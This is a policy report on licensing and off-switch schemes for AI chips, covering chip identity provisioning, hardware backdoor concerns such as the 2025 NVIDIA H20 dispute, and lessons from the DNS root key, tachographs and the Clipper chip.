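A chip's identity begins with a secret random number set at the factory. In Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance allows the chip to generate this number, an outside machine to supply it, or the chip to combine its own number with one from outside. If an outside machine supplies the whole number, someone at the factory might keep a copy and later impersonate the chip. Outside supervisors should therefore insist that the chip contribute at least part of the number.

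The chip next sends a request for a certificate, which the chipmaker's system signs. In the first version of Caliptra, someone between the chip and that system could replace the request with one for their own key. Version 2.0 protects the request against tampering. Supervisors could also compare the number of chips finished with the number of certificates signed. If a factory finished 100,000 chips and the system signed 100,020 certificates, someone would have to explain the extra 20.

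Counting won't stop the chipmaker from certifying a server a year later, after the supervisors have left. The supervisors could prevent this by issuing a second certificate for each chip they had seen. Verifiers would then require both certificates. The chipmaker would still know every chip's identity, but it couldn't create new identities alone.

A mistake at this stage lasts, because a Caliptra factory certificate expires on the last day of the year 9999. As a partial remedy, the chip has two small sets of fuses that its owner can fill once with new random data. This gives the chip an additional identity, which a thief who copied the factory secret earlier can't reproduce. The owner has to register the new identity carefully, because an impostor with the factory secret could try to register a false one. These steps protect an honest owner, but a regulator would need its own representative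 at the registration, because a dishonest owner could register a server instead of the chip.

Even careful supervision works only if the chip's random numbers are unpredictable. If the chipmaker designed the random number generator so that its output was predictable to them, they could work out the secrets without entering the factory. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that random number generators are hard to verify, and suggests adding some security blocks that don't use them.

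### Open designs and rival processors

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for such weaknesses. The security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra's code and found several noteworthy flaws in the part that manages identities for other components. With a closed design, only reviewers the chipmaker chose could have read the code.

But a deliberate weakness may survive public review. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method for generating random numbers. They suggest having states that distrust each other design the security components together and justify every choice, so that a choice with an ulterior motive would stand out.

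A published design also doesn't show that a particular chip follows it. Caliptra's specification doesn't cover building the component into a larger chip, testing the result or certifying it. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the security logic on reprogrammable chips, whose circuits users configure after manufacture. These chips may be easier to check for physical alterations because their structure is regular. Users could also arrange the same logic in different ways, so a saboteur at the factory couldn't easily predict which part of the chip would perform the license check.

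Aarne and Petrie propose that if rival blocs can't agree on one design, each could build its own processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their results differed. A backdoor that made one processor approve a forbidden job would fail because the other would reject it. Countries outside the blocs could trust the pair as long as the blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie give a rise in security overhead from 5% to 10% as an example of a tolerable increase.

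With only two processors, either bloc could stop the chip by making its own disagree. Three processors with a majority vote would prevent that, although two blocs could then outvote the third. The blocs also have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside another's. Even then, a flaw in the shared specification would affect every processor built to it.

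### Watching the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, member states or both oversee production of guarantee processors. Each major bloc could keep a representative on site. Factory machines might need a representative's authorization before they could make a different design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and customers would receive randomly chosen devices so that nobody could arrange to buy an altered batch.

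Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and image some of them in detail. If they select each device with probability p, the sample includes at least one of n altered devices with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. (In their footnote, Aarne and Petrie call this the chance that the sample includes none, but their 63% figure for 1,000 altered devices is the chance that it includes at least one.) The last column below assumes that inspectors image one in ten of the devices they sample.

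| Altered devices | Chance that at least one enters the sample | Chance that inspectors image at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

These are upper limits on detection, since inspectors may image an altered device and miss the change. Sampling works best against someone who needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training project, but does little against someone stealing a powerful model, who may need only one compromised device, according to Aarne and Petrie.

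Sampling also can't reveal a function that the chipmaker included in the official design, because every chip would contain it and every image would match the drawings. Inspectors would find it only if they understood the whole design well enough to recognize a circuit with no legitimate purpose.

### The H20 dispute

China accused NVIDIA in 2025 of having this kind of hidden control. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over the H20, a chip NVIDIA had developed to comply with American export restrictions. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the CAC, citing unnamed American AI experts, said NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

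A company can have such technology without putting it in a particular chip. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC described no mechanism in the H20. It required NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting material, which Chinese law does not normally treat as a penalty. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, went further, claiming that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

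NVIDIA repeated its denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post argues that kill switches would be a gift to hackers and create single points of failure, but it offers no technical evidence that an outsider could test. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences made the same criticism of NVIDIA's denial, according to Chinascope. Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* reported that a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs".

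Such proofs would be much harder to produce than proof of the accusation. China could have proved the accusation by remotely shutting down one H20 in front of independent experts. NVIDIA could run a million tests without a shutdown, and a critic could still say that none of them had sent the right signal. If the signal were a secret 128-bit number, there would be about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

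NVIDIA could have given better evidence by opening its firmware source code and chip design to inspectors, who could have rebuilt the firmware and imaged some chips. But this would have exposed its trade secrets, and the inspectors might still have missed a well-hidden function. The evidence would also have covered only the versions they examined. Petrie's proposal to add a license check to chips already in use shows how a chip with no shutdown function today could gain one through a signed update. An owner could refuse all updates, but would then miss fixes for known security flaws.

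Both sides had other reasons for their positions. NVIDIA expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had suggested using domestic chips in key confidential posts to avoid foreign backdoors. By mid-August, Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using H20s, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). NVIDIA's chips had become harder to sell, although nobody had publicly demonstrated a backdoor.

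A licensing scheme would make this kind of dispute harder to resolve, because its chips would have a declared mechanism for disabling them and foreign owners would have to believe that there was no second, undeclared one. NVIDIA's objection to single points of failure also applies to its own firmware signing key. The company may require several employees to approve each use of that key, but outsiders can't check this, so they can't rely on it.

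### The power to withhold repairs

Approvers can reject a bad firmware release, but they can't write a replacement. Petrie and Aarne expect firmware changes to need substantial help from chip designers, because the designs are proprietary and the chips accept only signed firmware.

Suppose researchers find that version 12 lets owners skip the license check. If the regulator immediately refuses licenses to chips running version 12, every lawful owner who has no newer version to install loses the use of their chips. If it waits for a repair, dishonest owners can use the flaw until then. The chipmaker decides how long the regulator faces this choice. It could repair its newest products first, or combine the repair with a change that the approvers had rejected.

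A regulation could set a deadline for security repairs and require chipmakers to release them separately from other changes. The chipmaker could also deposit its source code, build tools and documentation with a trustee. If it missed a deadline, the approvers could hire engineers to write the repair, although engineers new to the code might need months.

The chips would also have to accept an emergency release without the chipmaker's signature, for example if all four of the other approvers in a group of five signed it. Those four could then misuse emergency releases to bypass the chipmaker, and any one of them could block a repair.

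Having the source code doesn't let anyone repair a flaw in the silicon. Firmware can sometimes work around the flaw, but otherwise owners need new chips, which only the chipmaker can design. Moving the license check into hardware protects it from the chipmaker's firmware, but makes any mistake in the check much harder to correct.

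## What happened in other systems that divided keys among institutions?

Nobody has yet run a licensing scheme for AI chips, so evidence about how divided keys work must come from other systems. Three have useful public records: the keys that protect the top of the internet's naming system, the devices that record European truck drivers' hours, and the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The first two are still in use.

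### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. Lookups start from the root zone, a small file that records who runs .org, .com and every other top-level domain. Since 2010 this file has carried digital signatures. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can check the signatures and discard forged answers.

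ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds a long-term key through an affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). Verisign, an American company, holds a working key and uses it to sign the root zone. Resolvers are set to trust only the long-term key, so they accept Verisign's signatures only if ICANN has signed the working key with the long-term key. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign can easily replace the working key and does so every three months. Replacing the long-term key is hard because every resolver that checks signatures has to update its copy.

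ICANN usually holds four ceremonies a year to sign Verisign's next working keys. The *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedule from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, lists one on November 12, 2026 for the keys of the first quarter of 2027. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so ICANN produces a series to cover the quarter.

This limits what Verisign could do with its key. A dishonest employee there could sign a false root zone, but resolvers would stop accepting it when ICANN's current batch of signatures ran out. ICANN's key has no such limit, because ICANN could vouch for a working key that it had made itself, and resolvers would accept anything signed with that key. Verisign distributes the real file, so ICANN would still have to get the false answers to resolvers some other way, but the main restraint on ICANN is the ceremony.

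ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to use the long-term key:

| Barrier | Who must open it |
|---|---|
| Safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Safes holding the signing devices and the smart cards that activate them | One person from each of two pairs of safe controllers |
| Deposit boxes, each holding one outsider's smart cards | Three of seven outside representatives, each with a physical key |

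The outside representatives come from the internet community and have no affiliation with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Nobody may hold two roles, so people with access to ICANN's key can't also have access to Verisign's, and auditors can't have access to either. A separate group of outsiders protects the encrypted backups, which ICANN can restore only if five of the group's seven members contribute their shares.

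ICANN puts the chance of finding a group willing to collude at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of the people involved are dishonest. For the signing ceremony, the chance is about 1 in 11 million. This is the product of three probabilities: about 0.38% that at least three of seven representatives are dishonest, about 0.95% that each of the two pairs of controllers includes a dishonest person, and 0.25% that one particular administrator and one particular witness are both dishonest.

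That figure assumes that people become dishonest independently. An order from ICANN's management might get the administrator, the witness and both controllers to comply at once. Only the representatives would then be left to refuse, and the chance of finding three dishonest ones is about 1 in 270.

The representatives also have less power than holders of a k-of-n signing key would. Before anyone signed the root, Verisign (2008) proposed splitting the long-term key among several organizations. Under the arrangement ICANN adopted, the representatives carry keys to metal boxes, but ICANN keeps the boxes, the cards inside them and the signing devices in its safes.

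### The US government's approval

Until 2016, a third institution had to approve changes to the root zone file. This was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, according to ICG, the group that coordinated the end of this role. Under ICANN's test plan for the launch of signing, NTIA also had to authorize the batch of signatures that ICANN returned to Verisign.

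NTIA's approval was a step in the software that ICANN and Verisign used, so NTIA could block a change, but it held neither signing key. After NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role, the two organizations planned to run a second copy of the system alongside the first. According to ICANN and Verisign's *Root Zone Administrator Proposal*, the copy needed no new code, only new credentials that authenticated each request without authorizing it. The proposal dates from August 2015 (ICANN, *RZMS Parallel Testing Final Report*, 2016), and the transition was complete in 2016 (dotmagazine, 2022).

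Resolvers needed no update when NTIA left, because they had never checked for its approval. For the same reason, ICANN and Verisign could technically have bypassed NTIA at any time. A chip that counted the approvers' signatures itself would prevent such a bypass.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, the lock on one of the safes failed during routine maintenance and the safe wouldn't open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that the contents were not at risk and that the ceremony could move to a complete replica of the site in Culpeper, Virginia. According to an outside representative's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a locksmith expected to drill through the safe in a few hours but needed two days. Three representatives, the minimum for the ceremony, were able to stay. On February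 15, Davies (2020), the president of PTI, announced that the safe was open, and the ceremony went ahead that evening.

Internet users noticed nothing, because the signatures from the previous ceremony lasted until the end of March. The quorum was a risk that week, since one more departure would have left too few representatives to sign. ICANN could cope with the failure because its schedule had weeks of slack and it had the second site in reserve.

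The pandemic was a much harder test, because it kept the representatives from traveling at all. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), a board resolution of April 16, ranked four options for the next ceremony:

- hold it in Virginia as planned
- hold it in Virginia with only the three representatives who lived in the United States, all of whom would have to attend
- hold it in California with local staff and no representatives in the room
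- stop signing the root zone and ask the operators of resolvers everywhere to turn off signature checking

Without a ceremony, resolvers that check signatures would have begun to fail in July. ICANN chose the third option. ICANN's *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) reported that four representatives were sending in their credentials. Its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explained that different staff members in the Los Angeles area would keep the credentials. On April 23, seven people carried out the ceremony on site while the representatives took part by video.

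For that ceremony, ICANN's staff held everything they needed to use the key. Davies had raised the idea on a mailing list in March and mentioned drilling open the deposit boxes as another way to get the cards. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. The board also listed a loss of trust among the risks.

ICANN relied on openness to make up for the missing outsiders. An outside auditor supervised, anyone could watch the live broadcast, and IANA published the script, the camera footage and the logs in *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020). These measures make it likely that someone would notice a misuse of the key, but they can't prevent one, as a representative can by staying away.

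ICANN also signed nine months of working keys instead of three, kept the later batches itself and planned to release them to Verisign on the normal schedule. This resembles the reserve of signed licenses that a trustee could hold for AI chips. ICANN's reserve was fairly safe because each signature covered a working key that Verisign had already submitted, so a thief could not have used it to approve a different key. But for the rest of the year, the representatives lost their regular chance to withhold approval.

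ICANN itself wrote the exception to the rules meant to restrain it. One of its internal committees revised the practice statement on April 6, ten days before the board voted. The committee had no duty to invite public comment, although staff did consult the representatives, the auditor and Verisign. The 2025 edition still permits "variances" from the normal controls in a disaster if the operator's own management consents. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. A chip-licensing scheme will need emergency rules too. Its designers could require the outside key holders to approve those rules in advance, along with a date on which any emergency ends.

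### Replacing the root key

ICANN first planned to replace the long-term key in October 2017, but postponed this for a year because data from resolvers suggested that some did not yet have the new one. It generated the next replacement in 2023 but had to abandon it. All the institutions involved in the ceremonies depended on one manufacturer's signing devices, and ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the manufacturer had decided to stop making them. Those devices can't export keys in a form that another maker's hardware accepts, so moving to new hardware meant starting again with a new key, as ICANN (2024) told a mailing list.

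ICANN generated the present key in April 2024, and it appeared in the root zone in January 2025. Most resolvers add a new key automatically after seeing it for 30 days. Among resolvers that report their keys, more than 95% had the new one after about 500 days. ICANN switched to it on October 11, 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, some systems had trouble, and ICANN will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

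This planned replacement will have taken 33 months from generation to revocation, with no hostile party trying to delay it. ICANN says it could publish an interim key within 48 hours if the old key leaked, but operators would still have to install it. In a similar system for AI chips, some owners would have reason to refuse to install a new key.

No misuse of the root key has come to light since 2010. The quorum may be part of the reason, but the audits and broadcasts would also deter an insider, and anyone who compared false signatures with the published ones could see the misuse. The main difference from AI chips is that resolver operators check the signatures voluntarily. If ICANN abused its key or stopped signing, they could turn off the check and carry on without its protection, whereas the owner of a licensed chip could not turn off the license check.

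### Truck drivers' hours

The owner's consent matters much less in the second system. European law limits how long truck drivers may work without rest, and a device called a digital tachograph records their driving, speed and distance. Drivers and haulage companies can earn more by breaking the limits, so the people who use the device every day often have a reason to defeat it.

A sensor on the gearbox sends pulses to a recording unit in the cab, and the driver inserts a personal smart card. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC Appendix 11* (2016) describes three levels of keys that make the records trustworthy. At the first level, a European root authority, under the Commission's responsibility, certifies one public key for each country. At the second, each country's authority uses its own key to certify the keys in recording units and cards,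 and keeps a register of which key went into which device. The third level consists of the keys in the equipment, which manufacturers, specialist companies or public authorities may generate and insert, according to the British version of *Appendix 11*.

| Party | Power | What the party could do by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| European root authority | Certifies each country's key | Create a false national authority |
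| National authority | Certifies devices and issues cards | Issue extra cards or cards in false names |
| Manufacturer | Builds the devices and may insert their keys | Copy keys or hide a function |
| Workshop | Installs and calibrates the device | Make it record the wrong speed and distance |
| Driver or haulage company | Operates the truck and the card | Block the sensor or use another driver's card |

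A tachograph manufacturer needs a certificate from a national authority before its device is acceptable across Europe, whereas an AI chipmaker runs its own certificate system. A stolen national key would do less damage than a stolen root key, because the thief could certify equipment only in that country's name.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the root authority for digital tachographs. *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy*, by Bishop and Nordvik, sets out its rules. The root authority controls national authorities by approving their policies before it serves them. In 2025 it found that the Dutch policy conformed to the European ones and said it was ready to serve organizations operating under that policy, according to its letter in ERCA's *Approval NL Policy digital and smart tachographs*. An international body could likewise review the rules of national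 chip-license issuers and withhold its certificate from any issuer whose rules were unacceptable, without having to judge individual licenses.

Within a country, the roles may not be separate. UNECE's *Project plan for AETR Contracting Parties* (2006), written to help countries outside the European Union adopt the tachograph, gave Lithuania as an example. One organization there issued the cards, maintained the security policy, approved the workshops and enforced the rules on drivers' hours. The plan described this as an administrative arrangement that affects how long the introduction takes. A small country may save a good deal of time and money this way, but if the organization approved a bad workshop, its own inspectors would have to expose the mistake.

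Drivers could commit the best-known frauds without any of the upper keys. A driver could put a strong magnet next to the gearbox sensor, which stopped it sending pulses, so the tachograph recorded a moving truck as parked. A driver could also lend a card to another driver, who used it to split one long day's driving between two people's records. In both cases the certificates were genuine and the signatures valid, because the false information entered the system before the device signed it.

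A workshop can also introduce errors by entering the wrong constant in the recording unit, which divides the sensor's pulses by that constant to calculate distance. If a truck's sensor produces 8,000 pulses per kilometer but the workshop enters 8,800, the unit records only 91% of the true distance and speed, so a truck traveling at 99 kilometers an hour appears to be doing 90. The workshop needs a special card to change the constant, and the change leaves a record with the workshop's identity, but that record doesn't show whether the technician was honest or bribed.

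Investigators catch these frauds by looking for magnets and broken seals, and by checking whether fuel receipts or toll records show that a supposedly parked truck was on the road. Newer tachographs also compare the sensor's readings with a second source of motion data, and the "smart" models fitted to new trucks since 2019 record the truck's position by satellite. Dividing the certificate powers made counterfeit devices and cards harder to produce, but the useful safeguards against magnets were physical inspection and independent measurements.

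A data center's owner controls a chip's surroundings much as a driver controls the space around a gearbox. If a chip estimated its work from its power consumption, the owner might interfere with the power sensor, and the chip would sign the false figure. As with the workshops, someone also has to install the chips, register their identities and confirm where they are, so a scheme could guard its license keys perfectly and still depend on hundreds of local technicians.

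The main difference is that a tachograph only keeps records. A truck with a bad record can stay on the road until an officer stops it, and its owner can dispute the evidence before paying a fine. A mistake by a technician or a national authority could stop a licensed chip from working before anyone had looked into it.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed a chip that would encrypt phone calls strongly but let the authorities listen in with legal permission. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that the chip sent a copy of the call's key at the start of each encrypted call, encrypted under a second key that the government could obtain. Anyone who intercepted the call and decrypted the copy of its key could then decrypt the conversation.

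Each chip had its own secret key for this purpose, and two escrow agents each held half. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other was an office of the Treasury Department. An investigator with a lawful wiretap would identify the chip, ask both agents for their halves and combine them.

The designers made each half of the 80-bit key a full 80-bit number, and adding the two bit by bit without carrying produced the key. One half on its own revealed nothing about the key, so an agent working alone would have had to try all 2^80 possible keys, which would take about 38 million years at a billion tries per second. If the halves had been the first and last 40 digits of the key, an agent who knew one half would have had to try only 2^40 possibilities for the other, which takes about 18 minutes at the same speed.

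The division therefore protected very well against a thief or corrupt employee at one agency, but did much less to ensure that a wiretap was justified. The agents were to release their halves of the key when an investigating agency certified that it had legal authority, without reconsidering the judge's decision. Once combined, the halves could also unlock any recorded call from the same chip, including calls outside the period the judge had approved. Only written procedures required investigators to give up the key afterwards, so preventing misuse depended on the courts, those procedures and the investigators' honesty.

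In May 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, drafted a paper showing that users could get around the government's access. The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw would let two people use the chip for a conversation that the police could not decrypt, but would not let an outsider break into a call. NIST (1994) replied that the technology met its basic design objective of giving users strong security while still helping the police with lawful wiretaps, and emphasized that the scheme was voluntary for private companies.

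The Clipper chip still worked as intended for anyone who used it normally, and most people would have had no reason to do otherwise. But the government most wanted to listen to criminals, who did have a reason to evade wiretaps. Adding more escrow agents, even in other countries, would not have stopped them, because they could evade a wiretap without any agent's half of the key. Dividing AI chip licensing among institutions has the same limit if owners can run the chips without a license.

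The political objections concerned the escrow agents, because privacy advocates distrusted an arrangement in which two government agencies held the keys. Both agencies answered to the president, as do the departments that review export licenses, so separating them offered little protection against a president who wanted the keys. NIST, one of the two supposedly independent agents, was also defending the scheme in public. Adding a court or a private organization as a third agent might have answered some of this criticism.

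Industry executives had a different fear, according to The New York Times, which was that the government would begin with a voluntary standard and later require the technology in private products or in equipment for export. The government could not settle this by dividing the keys differently, because the fear was about future legal requirements. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

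A caller could not have noticed the misuse of a Clipper key, whereas the owner of an AI chip would know at once if it stopped working. This is the main difference between the two systems, but it does not apply to the information that chips report about their location and work. If a verifier passed that information to an intelligence agency, the owner would not know, just as a Clipper user would not have known that the two halves of their key had been combined.

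## How do the complete arrangements compare?

The tachograph system and the internet's root key divide some powers between institutions and leave others with a single institution. Anyone designing a licensing scheme for AI chips would have to assign all of these powers. The five arrangements compared here, none of which exists in full, range from a chipmaker that holds every key to a treaty under which states check one another and nobody can switch off a chip.

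| Arrangement | Signs the policy | Signs licenses | Checks attestations | Signs firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker-run | Chipmaker | Chipmaker | Chipmaker | Chipmaker |
| Regulator-led | Regulator | Regulator | Chipmaker | Chipmaker |
| Split | Regulator | Separate license office | Certified third party | Chipmaker |
| Treaty-run | Group of states | National authorities | Chipmaker or third party | Chipmaker, with the states' approval |
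| Verification-only | Nobody; the rules stay in the treaty | Nobody | The states check each other | Chipmaker, using a design the states have reviewed |

### Where the five arrangements come from

Parts of the chipmaker-run arrangement are already in use. NVIDIA checks its own chips, and Intel sells licenses for extra features on its processors, but neither company issues licenses to enforce a safety rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI computing and concludes that self-regulation effectively rules out those that need modified hardware or coordination between firms. The idea that a chipmaker would volunteer to license its customers' chips is therefore an extrapolation from current practice.

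The regulator-led arrangement follows Petrie's 2024 design, in which a regulator decides on and signs licenses and the chipmaker only delivers them. Having the chipmaker also check attestations is an extrapolation from that design, though a natural one, because the chipmaker already keeps the record of genuine device keys.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) separates rule-making, enforcement and verification, and compares them to a tax code, the withholding of tax from wages, and audits. The split arrangement gives these three jobs to three organizations, with CSET's certified third party as the verifier. The separate license office is an extrapolation from the paper, which proposes that one central authority both set the quotas and issue the licenses.

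That authority could be a national regulator or a treaty body, and a treaty body would amount to a global licensing office. Each chip would have a budget of operations, and the office could refuse to renew it if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or was linked to a banned user. It could also refuse all renewals to halt dangerous AI development, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues call their proposal a "Compute Pause Button". They also want an international body or a group of trusted parties to certify chip designs and oversee firmware updates. If one organization did all of this, it would have nearly as much power as the chipmaker in a chipmaker-run scheme.

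The treaty-run arrangement combines two ideas from Aarne and Petrie. States jointly approve the rules chips enforce, and governments issue operating licenses. The comparison below uses the version in which a license from any of several major states is enough. Having a chipmaker or third party run the system day to day is an extrapolation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress toward AI much smarter than humans. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and each could veto the treaty's technical body. Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. The draft relies on inspectors instead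 of operating licenses, although the Council could disable chips remotely if nobody could verify what the chips were doing.

Aarne and Petrie also describe the verification-only arrangement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include operating licenses and four include kill switches. Two have neither and rely on inspections, monitoring and similar checks.

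### Favoring a customer and cutting off a rival

Nobody has tested a complete scheme, so the outcomes below are inferences from the designs. They assume Petrie's 6.8-day licenses, with one loaded and one spare, so a chip can run for up to two weeks after it stops receiving new ones.

| Arrangement | Who can favor a customer alone | Who can cut off a rival's chips alone | Who can prevent the cutoff | Time until the chips stop |
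|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker-run | Chipmaker | Chipmaker | A court | Up to two weeks |
| Regulator-led | Regulator, or chipmaker by passing bad chips | Regulator or chipmaker | A court | Up to two weeks |
| Split | License office, or verifier by passing bad chips | Regulator, license office, verifier or chipmaker | A court or appeals body | Up to two weeks |
| Treaty-run | Each national authority, within the shared rules | Nobody, if owners can apply to several states directly | Any one licensing state | Up to two weeks, if every state refuses |
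| Verification-only | Each state, by shielding its own companies | Nobody | No cutoff to prevent | Chips keep running |

Favoritism toward a customer takes effect at the next license renewal, which is at most a week away. The split arrangement offers limited protection against it if the chip checks only the license office's signature, because the office can ignore a failed attestation and license the customer anyway. The verifier would know but could only report it. If the chip also required a signed pass from the verifier, a customer would have to corrupt both offices, but any outage at the verifier would then stop chips directly.

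The chipmaker can still cut off a rival under the split arrangement by revoking the certificates of the rival's chips, which would then fail the verifier's check. It can also use its firmware key to bypass the other parties in the first three arrangements, unless someone else must approve its firmware releases.

In the treaty-run arrangement, a national authority can license a company it favors, but the shared rules still apply to the company's chips. The protection against cutoffs also means that the other states can't use licenses to punish a state that cheats, because that state would keep licensing its own data centers.

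MIRI's draft instead guards against favoritism by requiring inspectors from both the United States and China to give written approval at the site before anyone starts a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. It bans larger runs. Joint approval stops either country from quietly favoring its own companies, but it also lets each hold up the other's permitted work. The draft is weaker on suspected secret sites. Inspecting one requires the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

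Chips without an off-switch can still be stopped in other ways. MIRI's draft allows any member, acting alone, to sabotage or bomb a project if it has credible evidence that the project is building superintelligence. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but an attacker on the Council could presumably veto a finding against itself. States in a verification-only agreement could also turn to sanctions or force, which would be slower than withholding a license and much more dangerous.

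### Stolen keys and urgent repairs

If a thief copies the license key, or researchers find a flaw that lets owners skip the license check, the chips will need new firmware. Writing and testing it may take days or months under any arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can replace a stolen license key | Who can repair a firmware flaw | Who else can delay the repair | How long a dishonest owner can avoid it |
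|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker-run | Chipmaker | Chipmaker | Nobody | Life of the chip |
| Regulator-led | Chipmaker, at the regulator's request | Chipmaker | Nobody | Life of the chip |
| Split | Chipmaker, at the license office's request | Chipmaker | Verifier, by failing chips that run the new firmware | Life of the chip |
| Treaty-run | Chipmaker, with the states' approval | Chipmaker, with the states' approval | Any state with a veto | About three months |
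| Verification-only | There is no license key | Chipmaker | Each state, on its own chips | Life of the chip, but other states can see the old version |

Honest owners will install firmware with a new public key because they need it to use their next genuine license. An owner with forged licenses has no reason to install it, and the old firmware will keep accepting forgeries. Petrie similarly warns that a flaw in a single firmware release could be exploited indefinitely on chips that are never updated to a later one.

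The treaty-run arrangement does better here because its firmware updates expire, so forged licenses can't keep a chip running on the old version for long. This protection fails only if the flaw also lets the owner bypass the expiry date. The other licensing arrangements could adopt expiring firmware, but doing so would give the chipmaker one more way to stop everyone's chips.

However, the treaty-run arrangement may be the slowest to approve a repair, since one state can hold it up. In an emergency, MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body immediately change some treaty limits, including the training thresholds, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft doesn't apply this procedure to firmware, but states could similarly let a few signers approve an urgent repair for 30 days. A harmful release would then last a month at most, though the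 chips would still need another approved version to move to.

### Breakdown and insolvency

Disputes between the parties can stop chips even when nobody has broken a rule or stolen a key.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the chips by walking out | Who can keep them running | Time until they stop | If the chipmaker becomes insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker-run | Chipmaker | Whoever takes over its keys | Up to two weeks | Licenses, checks and repairs all end |
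| Regulator-led | Regulator or chipmaker | Regulator, if only the chipmaker leaves | Up to two weeks | Regulator must deliver licenses and check chips itself; repairs end |
| Split | License office or verifier | A trustee with reserve licenses | Up to two weeks | Licenses continue; checks need copies of the chipmaker's records; repairs end |
| Treaty-run | Any state with a veto over updates | States that can extend the current update | Up to three months | States can approve repairs but must find someone to write them |
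| Verification-only | Nobody | Each owner | They don't stop | Chips run, but unrepaired flaws make their reports less reliable |

Insolvency is most dangerous under the chipmaker-run arrangement, because the signing keys would be among the company's most valuable assets. Creditors would want the highest price for them, and a buyer would gain power over every chip the company had sold. Even before a sale, the administrator could charge owners for renewals, and owners with idle data centers would pay a lot. A law could prevent this by requiring the keys to pass to a named trustee. Under the regulator-led arrangement, the regulator would have two weeks to set up its own delivery service, so it should have one ready beforehand.

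No arrangement can stop a determined state from leaving a treaty. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. But the clusters are on that state's territory, and it may refuse. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state that can make its own chips could leave a treaty-run scheme gradually, by producing chips without the guarantee processor. That would give the other members time to react. A verification-only agreement could collapse in a day, because every member already has unrestricted chips.

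### The case for agreements without an off-switch

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than a "ruleset-based" one, in which the rules are built into the chips. If a state discovers that its rival has secretly found a way around the rules, under a verification-based agreement it can resume the forbidden work at once. Under a ruleset-based agreement, its own chips still enforce the rules, and it may need a long time to remove the restrictions. The first state to defect therefore gains a bigger lead under a ruleset-based agreement, and has more reason to defect.

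They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one defects, a race follows, and with probability p it ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Otherwise the first defector wins with probability q. A win is worth W, and losing is worth 0. The expected value of defecting first is:

W × (1 − p) × q

The agreement holds as long as this is below 1.

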